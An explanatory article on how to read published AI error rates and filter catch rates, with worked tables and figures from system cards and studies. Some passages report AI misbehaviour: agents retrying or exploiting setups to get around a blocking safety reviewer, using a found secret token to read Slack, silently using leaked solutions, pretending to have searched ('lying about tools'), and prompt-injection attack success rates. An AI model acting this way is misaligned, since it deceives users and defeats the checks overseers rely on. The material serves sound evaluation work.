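# Published error rates for AI systems: failure rates by category and the catch rates of filters

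## The two percentages and the terms needed to read them

An AI system's error rate is the number of failures testers observe divided by the number of cases they test. Developers of chatbots, image generators and coding agents publish these rates for particular kinds of task or harm. Increasingly, they also publish a second percentage, the share of those failures that an automated filter stops before they reach anyone. For instance, the maker of a health chatbot might write, "The model is wrong in 2% of answers about medicine doses. Our filter catches 90% of errors."

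The 2% is a share of all the answers about doses, while the 90% is the share of the wrong answers that the filter stops. The 90% doesn't measure how the filter treats the other 98% of answers. It is also easy to misread as the share of stopped answers that are wrong. A table of whole numbers shows which total each percentage is taken from.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer collects 100,000 answers about medicine doses, and pharmacists check every one and find 2,000 wrong answers. The developer then runs the filter over the whole set. It stops 1,800 of the wrong answers and 980 of the 98,000 correct ones.

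| | Wrong answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops | 1,800 | 980 | 2,780 |
| Filter releases | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Statisticians call this layout a two-by-two table or confusion matrix. The category is the stated kind of task or harm to which a failure rate applies, in this case answers about medicine doses. The grader is the person or model that classifies each output as a failure or not, in this case the pharmacists. A filter is any automated check that can block, hold back or flag a model's output or action. Each rate is one number in the table divided by another.

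| Term | What it is a share of | Sum | Result | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | cases tested | 2,000 / 100,000 | 2% | error rate |
| Catch rate | real failures | 1,800 / 2,000 | 90% | recall, sensitivity, true positive rate |
| Miss rate | real failures | 200 / 2,000 | 10% | false negative rate |
| False alarm rate | acceptable outputs | 980 / 98,000 | 1% | false positive rate |
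| Precision | everything the filter stops | 1,800 / 2,780 | about 65% | positive predictive value |
| Residual rate | released answers | 200 / 97,220 | about 0.21% | |

Catch rate and precision have the same numerator, the 1,800 wrong answers that the filter stopped, which is one reason people mix them up. The false alarm rate is also easy to misread. The filter stopped only 1% of good answers, yet these made up about 35% of everything it stopped (980 of 2,780 answers).

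The residual rate is the rate of failures that remain after filtering, and it has two possible denominators. The 200 wrong answers that get through are 0.21% of the answers released and 0.20% of the answers the model produced. The difference is small in this example but grows as the filter stops more answers. Multiplying the failure rate by the miss rate (2% × 10%) also gives 0.20%, but this shortcut works only if the catch rate applies to the same failures that the failure rate counts.

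The example so far assumes that the filter checks every answer. Coverage is the share of failures that the filter checks, whether or not it catches them. If a quarter of the wrong answers went out through a voice feature that the filter does not check, coverage would be 75%. The filter would stop 90% of the remaining 1,500 wrong answers, or 1,350, and 650 would reach users instead of 200. The 90% catch rate would still hold for the wrong answers it checked, but the filter would stop only 67.5% of all wrong answers. Real products have such gaps by design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that can edit files inside the user's own project without a check, while the filter examines riskier steps such as shell commands.

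A catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, because a filter that blocks everything catches 100% of failures. Anthropic's two-stage filter shows the tradeoff between the two rates. The quick first stage alone misses 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flagged, cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

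All these rates are estimates from a limited number of cases. A confidence interval is the range of true rates compatible with the observed count, at a stated level such as 95%. If a system gives 2,000 wrong answers in 100,000, its failure rate is 2% and the 95% interval runs from about 1.9% to 2.1%. Two wrong answers in 100 give the same rate, but the interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%.

### Why precision falls when failures are rare

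Suppose 1% of the questions users send a chatbot are about medicine doses, and it answers 2% of those wrongly. A sample of 100,000 answers from all its traffic would include about 1,000 about doses, of which about 20 would be wrong. The failure rate for the category is 2%, while the prevalence of wrong dose answers, meaning their share of all answers, is 0.02%.

If the filter runs on all 100,000 answers with the same catch rate and false alarm rate, it stops 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 1% of the other 99,980, or about 1,000. Only 18 of the about 1,018 answers it stops are wrong, so precision falls from 65% to 1.8% even though the filter's two rates haven't changed. To get back to 65%, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one good answer in 10,000.

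In symbols, with p for prevalence, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate:

precision = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

As the prevalence p falls, real catches fall with it, but false alarms stay close to f because nearly all the traffic is acceptable. For this filter, the two are equal at a prevalence of about 1.1%, and below that, most of what it stops is acceptable.

Many of the failures that developers worry about occur at rates far below that line. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that, before any filter acts, about 0.056% of conversation turns contain output that may break the company's harassment policy. The filter in the example, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, would have a precision of just under 5% on such traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a medical comparison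 in a footnote: if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among a million people, a test that finds 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy would flag 99 who have the disease and 9,999 who do not. OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania in roughly one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages from users, and bad replies to those messages must be rarer still.

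Medicine met this problem long before AI developers did. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states that sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate) are generally considered stable for a given test, while predictive values change with prevalence. Doctors often overlook the effect of prevalence. *Explaining computation of predictive values*, a randomised trial of ways to teach the calculation, cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians thought a woman with a positive screening mammogram had a 70–80% chance of cancer, when the correct figure was 7.8%.

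Using counts of people instead of percentages seems to make error rates easier to interpret. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives the example of a mammogram with a sensitivity of 90%, a false positive rate of 9% and a prevalence of 1%. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 without cancer. The precision is therefore about 9%. In another randomised trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 36.2% of students given whole-number counts calculated the predictive value correctly, compared with 21.6% of those given odds and likelihood ratios. The psychology students alone did not show this advantage, and nearly two thirds of all participants given counts still answered incorrectly.

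A filter with low precision can still be useful. In the rare-failure case, it cuts the wrong dose answers that reach users from 20 to 2. But it also withholds about 1,000 good answers or, if staff review each flagged answer, requires about 57 reviews for every real error. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does and how much a false alarm does. In Anthropic's coding agent, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, since the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. A false alarm that withholds correct dosing advice from a nurse at night does more harm.

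### Where the figures appear and who relies on them

System cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of a new model, often give both percentages. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote prompts meant to provoke forbidden images. An automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images (22.0%) violated policy, and the filters caught 658 of these (96.1%). The card doesn't give the number of acceptable images that the filters blocked, so a reader can fill in the "wrong" column of the two-by-two table but not the "good" column, and can't calculate the precision. The card for the next version, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, instead gives every outcome as a share of the same test prompts. For one of the two new models, 77.0% of prompts led to a safe image, 21.9% to an unsafe image that the filters blocked, and 1.09% to an unsafe image that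 a user would have seen.

Product announcements and engineering posts also include such figures, often for readers deciding whether to trust a feature. Anthropic's post describes a filter that approves a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The company calls the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads each request carefully.

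The European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to publish transparency reports, which according to the European Commission should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The reports are intended for regulators and civil society (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The templates that apply from the second half of 2025 include accuracy, precision and recall, which is the catch rate. Accuracy is the share of all the filter's decisions that are right, and it can be high even when the catch rate is very low. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first figures reported under these templates. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. For content posted by users, YouTube reported an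 accuracy of 98.9%, a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15%, which means 15 of every 10,000 violating items were caught.

Those numbers are compatible because the items the filter is meant to catch are rare. If YouTube's three figures describe a single sample, about 1.1% of its items were violations, and a filter that stopped nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. In the example with 20 wrong answers, a filter that stopped nothing would be more accurate (99.98%) than the one that catches 18 of them (99.0%).

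Counts of removals cannot replace recall and precision. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The rise could have come from more violations, better detection or more wrongful removals, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. According to Davy, recall affects users who want a safe service, while precision affects users whose posts a platform takes down.

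Error rates also appear in advertising, where a buyer may have little other information. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI documentation tools to hospitals, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit, as Healthcare Dive reported. The attorney general of Texas called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and signed an assurance of voluntary compliance.

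A hospital that read the statement about medicine doses would need to ask the developer several questions before relying on either percentage. Does any departure from the reference dose count as a wrong answer, or only one that could hurt a patient? Does the 2% come from questions that patients typed or from questions that testers wrote to trip the model up? Who judged the answers, and how often does that judge make mistakes? How many answers did the judge check, and how many were wrong? Is the 90% a share of all the chatbot's wrong answers, of only those that are run through the filter, or of a set of known errors that the developer put together for the test?

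## Defining the failure, the category and the unit counted

Pharmacists who grade answers about medicine doses need a rule for what counts as wrong. Suppose that, of the 2,000 wrong answers in the earlier example, 1,500 differ from the reference dose only by harmless rounding, 400 would make the treatment less effective, and 100 could injure the patient. The same chatbot answers then have a failure rate of 2% if the pharmacists count every difference, 0.5% if they ignore rounding, and 0.1% if they count only the answers that could injure the patient.

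A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the same effect in a real model. The test uses Auto-review, a protocol in which a second model checks some of a coding agent's commands and blocks those it judges unsafe. Each run begins just after a block. The agent can then stop, look for a safer route, retry much the same command, or exploit a badly configured setup to get around the check. OpenAI counts a retry or an exploit as a failure. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. Nearly all of those failures were retries, and the model exploited the setup in only 0.3% of runs, so counting only exploits would have given a failure rate about 17 times lower.

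### What counts as a hallucination

Many published error rates concern hallucinations, which are roughly false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Researchers don't agree on a more exact definition. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark in which models pick out the passages of a text that show emotion, counts a passage as hallucinated if it does not appear word for word in the source, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Dropping one word while copying a sentence therefore counts as a hallucination, even if the model has asserted nothing false. Three small models had rates between 12.3% and 16.3% on one of the tasks. *Tone Matters* (2026) asks models about details that are missing or illegible in a picture, and counts only invented specifics as hallucinations, not refusals or expressions of doubt.

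Changing the formula can affect individual scores more than comparisons. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asks models who wrote particular academic papers and computes a hallucination rate in three ways. One formula gives zero whenever all the errors are in one direction, so a model that names every real author and adds two invented ones gets a perfect score. The other two formulas count the invented names. Still, the three sets of results correlated at above 0.98 and ranked academic fields in the same order.

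Definitions also differ on whether an error counts as a hallucination when the system expresses doubt about it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate such errors from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The distinction matters because a user told "I'm not sure, but maybe 50 mg" has more reason to check the dose than one told "50 mg".

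Kim and colleagues propose reporting three rates, which testers measure by asking each question again in about ten other wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", which changing the prompt may fix. If every wording produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation", and fixing it probably requires outside information or retraining. If no wording produces the right answer but at least one produces a response that expresses uncertainty, the error counts as expressed uncertainty, not a hallucination.

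These labels depend on the wordings tried. Testing more wordings can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. A confident wrong answer to the question as the user worded it is no longer counted as a hallucination if the model expresses doubt under another wording. That rule may suit research into causes, but a published failure rate should be based on the answer the user received.

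### Severity grades

Developers often sort failures by severity and emphasize the rate for the most severe grades. The choice of grade can greatly change the reported rate. In OpenAI's simulated deployment of GPT-6 Astra, 13.62% of tasks were flagged at level 1 or 2 and 0.063% at level 3 or above. Readers can't interpret a "severe error rate", such as the "severe hallucination rate" that Pieces Technologies advertised, without knowing the rule that separates severe errors from the rest.

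OpenAI publishes part of its rule for rating misbehaviour by agents on a scale from 0 to 4. It defines level 3 as misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Its examples include deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring systems. Level 4 applies when the behaviour seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Overstated confidence is an example of low-severity misbehaviour.

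The examples help, but the definition leaves a lot to judgement. In one case that the company's monitor put at level 3, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent found a service's secret token in its settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Some engineers would see this as credential theft and others as ordinary debugging. The definition also requires both surprise and objection, so, read strictly, it excludes from level 3 any action the user could have foreseen, however much damage it does. Level 4 depends on the agent's plan rather than the harm, so carelessly deleting a company's database could stay at level 3, while a minor step in a larger scheme would reach level 4.

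In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI labelled 21 real internal transcripts as level 3 and another 63 as borderline. Its automated monitor rated the clear cases level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time, but the borderline ones only 69% of the time. It rated the borderline ones level 2 or higher 98.2% of the time, so it almost always flagged them, and the disagreement was about which level to assign. If borderline cases are anywhere near as common in real traffic as in this set, the level 3 rate depends heavily on how the grader treats them.

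Verbal labels are even less reliable than numbers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations in OpenAI's internal monitoring had triggered "moderate-severity" alerts, which went to human reviewers. In the Astra card, OpenAI calls flags at level 3 and above "higher-severity". The two phrases probably describe the same grade, because reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4 and no real conversation had reached the top level.

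Severity also depends on where an error occurs and who sees it. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) points out that a distortion in an irrelevant part of an output seldom affects care, but the same distortion elsewhere can lead to a misdiagnosis. An error that is obvious to a doctor may fool a patient. A rule for grading severity therefore has to state the task and the expected reader.

### Refusals and unanswered questions

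A chatbot can avoid wrong answers by declining to answer. Suppose two chatbots each receive 1,000 factual questions. Chatbot A answers 600 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and declines 300. Chatbot B answers 750 correctly and 200 incorrectly, and declines 50.

| Rule | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 14.3% | 21.1% |
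| Wrong or declined, as a share of all questions | 40% | 25% |
| Right minus wrong, divided by all questions | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Chatbot A has a lower failure rate than chatbot B if only wrong answers count as failures, but a higher one if declining to answer also counts. A chatbot that declined every question would have a failure rate of 0% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 avoids the problem by reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web access, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right minus wrong) was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. If the card had reported only the right-answer rate or only the wrong-answer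 rate, Mythos 5.1 would have looked better or worse than Mythos 5 depending on which was chosen.

No single rule for grading "don't know" answers would work for every question in a test of social bias that Anthropic also reports, because "cannot be determined" is correct when the text leaves the answer open and wrong when the text supplies it. Mythos 5.1 scored 100% on the open questions and 89.9% on the others.

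### Category edges and averages

Where a category's boundary is drawn can change its failure rate. In OpenAI's test of difficult prompts about hate, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable output 86.8% of the time, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The failure rate had apparently more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Its policy permits translating such text. The company left the score in the table with a note.

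Expanding the list of categories can also increase the number of flags, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. OpenAI tracked 6 misaligned behaviours in earlier cards and 11 in the Astra card.

Failure rates can also use different denominators. Anthropic tests whether models that find a leaked solution to a coding task use it without telling the user. It charts this "silent use rate" both as a share of all runs and as a share of the runs in which the model found the solution. The accompanying text gives 70.1% for Mythos 5.1 without specifying the denominator. If a model found the solution in half its runs, 70% of those runs would be 35% of all runs.

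An average over a broad category can hide a bad subcategory. The 100,000 dose answers might divide like this:

| | Answers | Wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses for adults | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Doses for children | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| All doses | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |

A parent who relies on the 2% average underestimates the risk fivefold. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If questions about children's doses rose to 20% of the total, the overall rate would be about 2.9%, even if the chatbot didn't change.

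The 2% is a micro-average, which pools all the answers. A macro-average, which gives each subcategory equal weight, would be about 5.6%. The two can differ widely when errors cluster. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) finds such a gap when models match medical phrases to standard codes, because a few invented codes recur often while most appear only a few times.

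In deliberately difficult workplace tasks, Astra produced a misaligned outcome 3.4% of the time overall, but the rate was 6.8% for unauthorised transactions and zero for destructive actions. With the default instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation, the overall rate fell to 3.0% and the rate for unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3%. The rate for data exfiltration (sending private data where it should not go) rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, but the table in OpenAI's card has no case counts, so a reader cannot tell whether that small rise is more than chance.

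### Claims, responses, conversations and users

Even with the failure and the category fixed, the rate depends on which unit the developer counts. In a hypothetical example, 400 people have 1,000 conversations with a chatbot. Each conversation contains five responses, with six factual claims per response. Graders find 150 wrong claims.

| Unit | Total | With at least one error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
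| Claim | 30,000 | 150 | 0.5% |
| Response | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| User | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The smallest and largest rates here differ twentyfold. Research on image-reading models uses similar pairs of measures. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) defines one rate for words and another for phases of the output, counting any phase that contains at least one wrong word.

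In the GPT-5.5 card, the size of the improvement over GPT-5.4 depends on whether claims or responses are counted. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response, which gives each response more chances to contain an error.

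The text gives no starting rates, but assumed ones show how the error rate per claim can fall more than the error rate per response. If GPT-5.4 gets 5% of claims wrong, makes 10 claims per response, and its errors are independent, about 40% of its responses contain an error (1 − 0.95^10). If GPT-5.5 makes 23% fewer errors per claim, its claim error rate is 3.85%. At 10 claims per response, about 32% of its responses would contain an error, a relative fall of 19%. If it made 26% more claims per response (12.6), about 39% would contain an error, a relative fall of only 3%.

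This calculation assumes that the 23% refers to wrong claims. Taken literally, the phrase means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, which is possible only if GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right. That could be true of conversations chosen because a model had made mistakes, but it would be a very different result.

The right unit depends on how the reader uses the answer. Someone who takes a single fact from it needs the error rate per claim, while someone who forwards the whole answer needs the error rate per response. The per-response rate favours short answers, and a model can lower its per-claim rate by padding answers with safe facts.

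Some developers change the severity threshold along with the unit. In its announcement of GPT-5.2, OpenAI notes that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level ones because most responses contain many claims. Yet in the system card for the same model, OpenAI counts any factual error at the claim level but only "major" errors at the response level. A chart for earlier models, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, uses the same kind of pair:

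| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

For gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims that were wrong (4.5%) is almost equal to the share of responses with a major error. The figures imply about 7.5 claims per response, so if errors were random, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. The reported share of responses is probably lower mostly because it leaves out minor errors, though some of the gap may come from errors that cluster in the same responses. The unit can also reverse a ranking, since o3 had a slightly lower share of wrong claims than GPT-4o but a higher share of responses with a major error.

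Turns and conversations are just as easy to confuse. For its simulated mental-health conversations, OpenAI writes that it checks "whether any assistant response violates policy", which suggests that each conversation passes or fails as a whole. But it defines the score as the share of assistant messages that comply. A conversation in which one of 20 assistant messages breaks the policy would fail under the first measure and score 95% under the second.

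### Repeated attempts

Agents take many actions in one task, and attackers can try many times. If q is the chance of failure on one try, the chance of no failure is 1 − q. For k independent tries these chances multiply to (1 − q)^k, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Failure rate per try | 10 tries | 15 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 14.0% | 63.4% |
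| 3.1% | 27.0% | 37.6% | 95.7% |

When the result is small, it is close to k × q. By the exact formula, an agent that makes a mistake in one action out of 1,000 would make at least one mistake in about 39% of tasks that take 500 actions.

Tests of prompt injection often measure the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The testing company Gray Swan ran 1,810 such attacks against Astra. According to OpenAI, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged across the targeted behaviours, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of single attacks that worked would be lower.

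Real attempts are not independent, so running the formula backwards does not give an accurate rate per attempt. Anthropic reports that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a 3.1% rate would give about 38% within 15. Working backwards from 20.0% would give 1.5% per attempt, about half the measured rate.

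The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If 80 scenarios out of 100 never fail and the other 20 fail on 15.5% of tries, the average is 3.1% per try, yet only about 18% of scenarios fail within 15 tries. Further tries add nothing in scenarios that never fail or have already failed. For any given average, this variation makes the share of scenarios that fail at least once lower than the formula gives. Attackers who learn from each refusal raise that share, but in real use repeated attempts also raise the chance of detection.

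For another set of attacks, Anthropic reports both attempts and scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Without extra safeguards, Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking failed in 0.54% of attempts in computer-use tasks and 0.56% in coding tasks. The computer-use failures all came from one of 14 scenarios, while the coding failures came from 13 of 40. If every attempt within each type of task had the same independent chance of failing, about 9 computer-use scenarios and 27 coding scenarios would be expected to have a failure. An engineer could start on the computer-use problem by fixing one scenario, but the coding weakness is more widespread. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding tasks, the attempt rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11.

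Two results can use the same unit and number of attempts and still not be comparable. Opus 5 had a 2.0% chance of failing within 15 attempts when Gray Swan used 1,130 attacks. Anthropic reports 4.8% for the same model in a later test that used 1,804 attacks and had Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers switched on.

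## Choosing the cases: difficult prompts or ordinary traffic

A failure rate depends on which cases the testers chose to run. The GPT-5.5 card gives two results for harassment that differ by a factor of more than 300. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, 82.2% of the model's outputs were acceptable, so 17.8% failed. The other result, the 0.056% of conversation turns mentioned earlier, is an estimate from a sample meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

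These figures differ in the difficulty of the cases and in the denominator. OpenAI built the first set around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The 17.8% is a share of test prompts chosen for the harassment category, while the 0.056% is a share of all turns, including those about recipes, homework and code, where harassment hardly ever comes up.

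### From a failure rate to a prevalence

The failure rate within a category and the prevalence across all traffic are linked by a simple identity:

prevalence = share of traffic in the category × failure rate within the category

For the wrong dose answers in the earlier example, that is 1% × 2%, or 0.02%. For harassment, OpenAI publishes an estimate of the prevalence but not the share of turns in the category. Suppose that share is 1%, and that a fifth of those turns are as hard as the difficult prompts. A million turns could then divide like this:

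| | Turns | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult turns involving harassment | 2,000 | 356 | 17.8% |
| Other turns involving harassment | 8,000 | 204 | 2.55% |
| All turns involving harassment | 10,000 | 560 | 5.6% |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All turns | 1,000,000 | 560 | 0.056% |

Here prompt difficulty accounts for about a threefold difference (17.8% against 5.6%), and the choice of denominator accounts for a hundredfold difference. If only 0.5% of turns involved harassment, the failure rate within the category would be 11.2%, and difficulty would account for much less of the gap. A reader who has only the two published figures can't tell how much each factor contributes.

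The identity holds only if both factors describe the same cases. Multiplying the 1% share by the 17.8% from the difficult set gives 0.178%, more than three times the prevalence in the table. The table also assumes that the model never produces harassment in the other 990,000 turns. If it sometimes insulted people who asked for help with homework, the table would need a separate row for those failures.

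Like the averages discussed earlier, prevalence depends on the mix of traffic. If a new role-play feature doubled the share of turns involving harassment, prevalence would double to 0.112%.

There is no standard factor for converting a score on difficult prompts into a prevalence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI staff, compare GPT-5.4's results on difficult prompts with the rates they measured in ChatGPT traffic after its release:

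| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 real turns |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

GPT-5.4 failed on difficult prompts about violence 2.5 times as often as on those about sexual content, but in real traffic, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. It passed every difficult prompt about non-violent wrongdoing but still failed in that category about 11 times in 100,000 real turns.

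### What difficult prompts measure

OpenAI introduced the difficult set because its recent models scored almost perfectly on an older one, which no longer showed small changes in safety. A random sample of traffic has the same weakness unless it is very large. If one model fails in one turn out of 1,000 and another in one out of 2,000, a sample of 1,000 turns will often show the same number of failures for both. A few hundred hard prompts can show a difference between the two models. Engineers can also read the failures to find the cause, as OpenAI did when it traced GPT-5.5's poor score on hate to translation requests.

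However, a test set built from one model's failures overstates that model's failure rate relative to other models. Suppose two models each fail on their own random 10% of prompts, and testers build a set from the first model's failures. If each model always responds the same way to the same prompt, the first will fail on the whole set and the second on about 10% of it, although they are equally safe. OpenAI tested Astra, for example, on adversarial prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The Astra card notes that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected for this reason and don't represent how those models perform on real traffic.

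Scores on difficult prompts can also change when the developer revises the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merges harassment and hate into one evaluation, on which GPT-5.5 scored 100%. In its own system card, GPT-5.5 had scored 82.2% for harassment and 86.8% for hate. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards because policies, graders and datasets all change.

The size of an improvement depends on the prompts too. An August update to that card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports factual errors on three sets: conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had an error rate more than 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on the medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. Publishing only the first result would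 make the improvement look about twice as large as it was on the other two sets.

In the same update, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, where another program plays a difficult user. The share of unsafe messages rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant change. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. Both results could be correct if the conversations that cause the extra failures are rare in practice. The trial with real users might also have been too small to detect a rise. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

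### Resampling past conversations

To estimate prevalence before a release, OpenAI replays old conversations with the new model, a method it calls deployment simulation. It first published such an estimate in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which put the share of outputs that would comply with the harassment policy at 99.9534%. That is the same as 46.6 failures per 100,000 outputs. For GPT-5.5, the steps were roughly these:

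1. OpenAI draws a sample of recent conversations between users and the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.
2. Software removes account identifiers and other identifying information.
3. OpenAI keeps each conversation up to a user's message, discards the old model's reply and has GPT-5.5 write a new one.
4. An automated grader, which makes mistakes of its own, labels each new reply for the kinds of failure that OpenAI tracks.
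5. OpenAI takes the share of replies with a given label as its estimate of how common that failure will be in use. If the grader flagged 112 of 200,000 replies for harassment, for example, the estimate would be 0.056%.

The sample used by Williams and colleagues leaves out much real use. It includes only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with a file attached. If people who keep their data private ask about more sensitive matters, the estimate doesn't reflect that.

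OpenAI lists other sources of error in the GPT-5.5 card. The mix of conversations changes over time, as do the company's systems for processing them, and the original setting of a conversation is hard to recreate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with the same model, the results sometimes differed significantly from what the model had done in real use. OpenAI called the method experimental. The estimates also don't account for filters, so OpenAI expected users to see fewer failures than it predicted.

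Replaying only one reply can also test the new model on a conversation it would not have produced, because the earlier replies came from the old model and the user was reacting to them. For example, the new model might have ended a hostile exchange at the second message, so the fifth message, which the test replays, would never have been written. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

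### How the forecasts compared with later traffic

Williams and colleagues tested the method on 20 kinds of failure in GPT-5.4. They registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, 2026. Nobody on the team looked at the results from real traffic until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcome, although they weren't made entirely before the release. The measured rates came from about 700,000 conversations between one and three weeks after launch, which the same graders labelled. The team also ran the method retrospectively on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

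Across the three models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 turns could mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. Some forecasts were much worse. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 turns:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
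|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was almost exact, even though the rate had tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. In these cases, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for harassment was too low by a factor of 1.7, and assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate.

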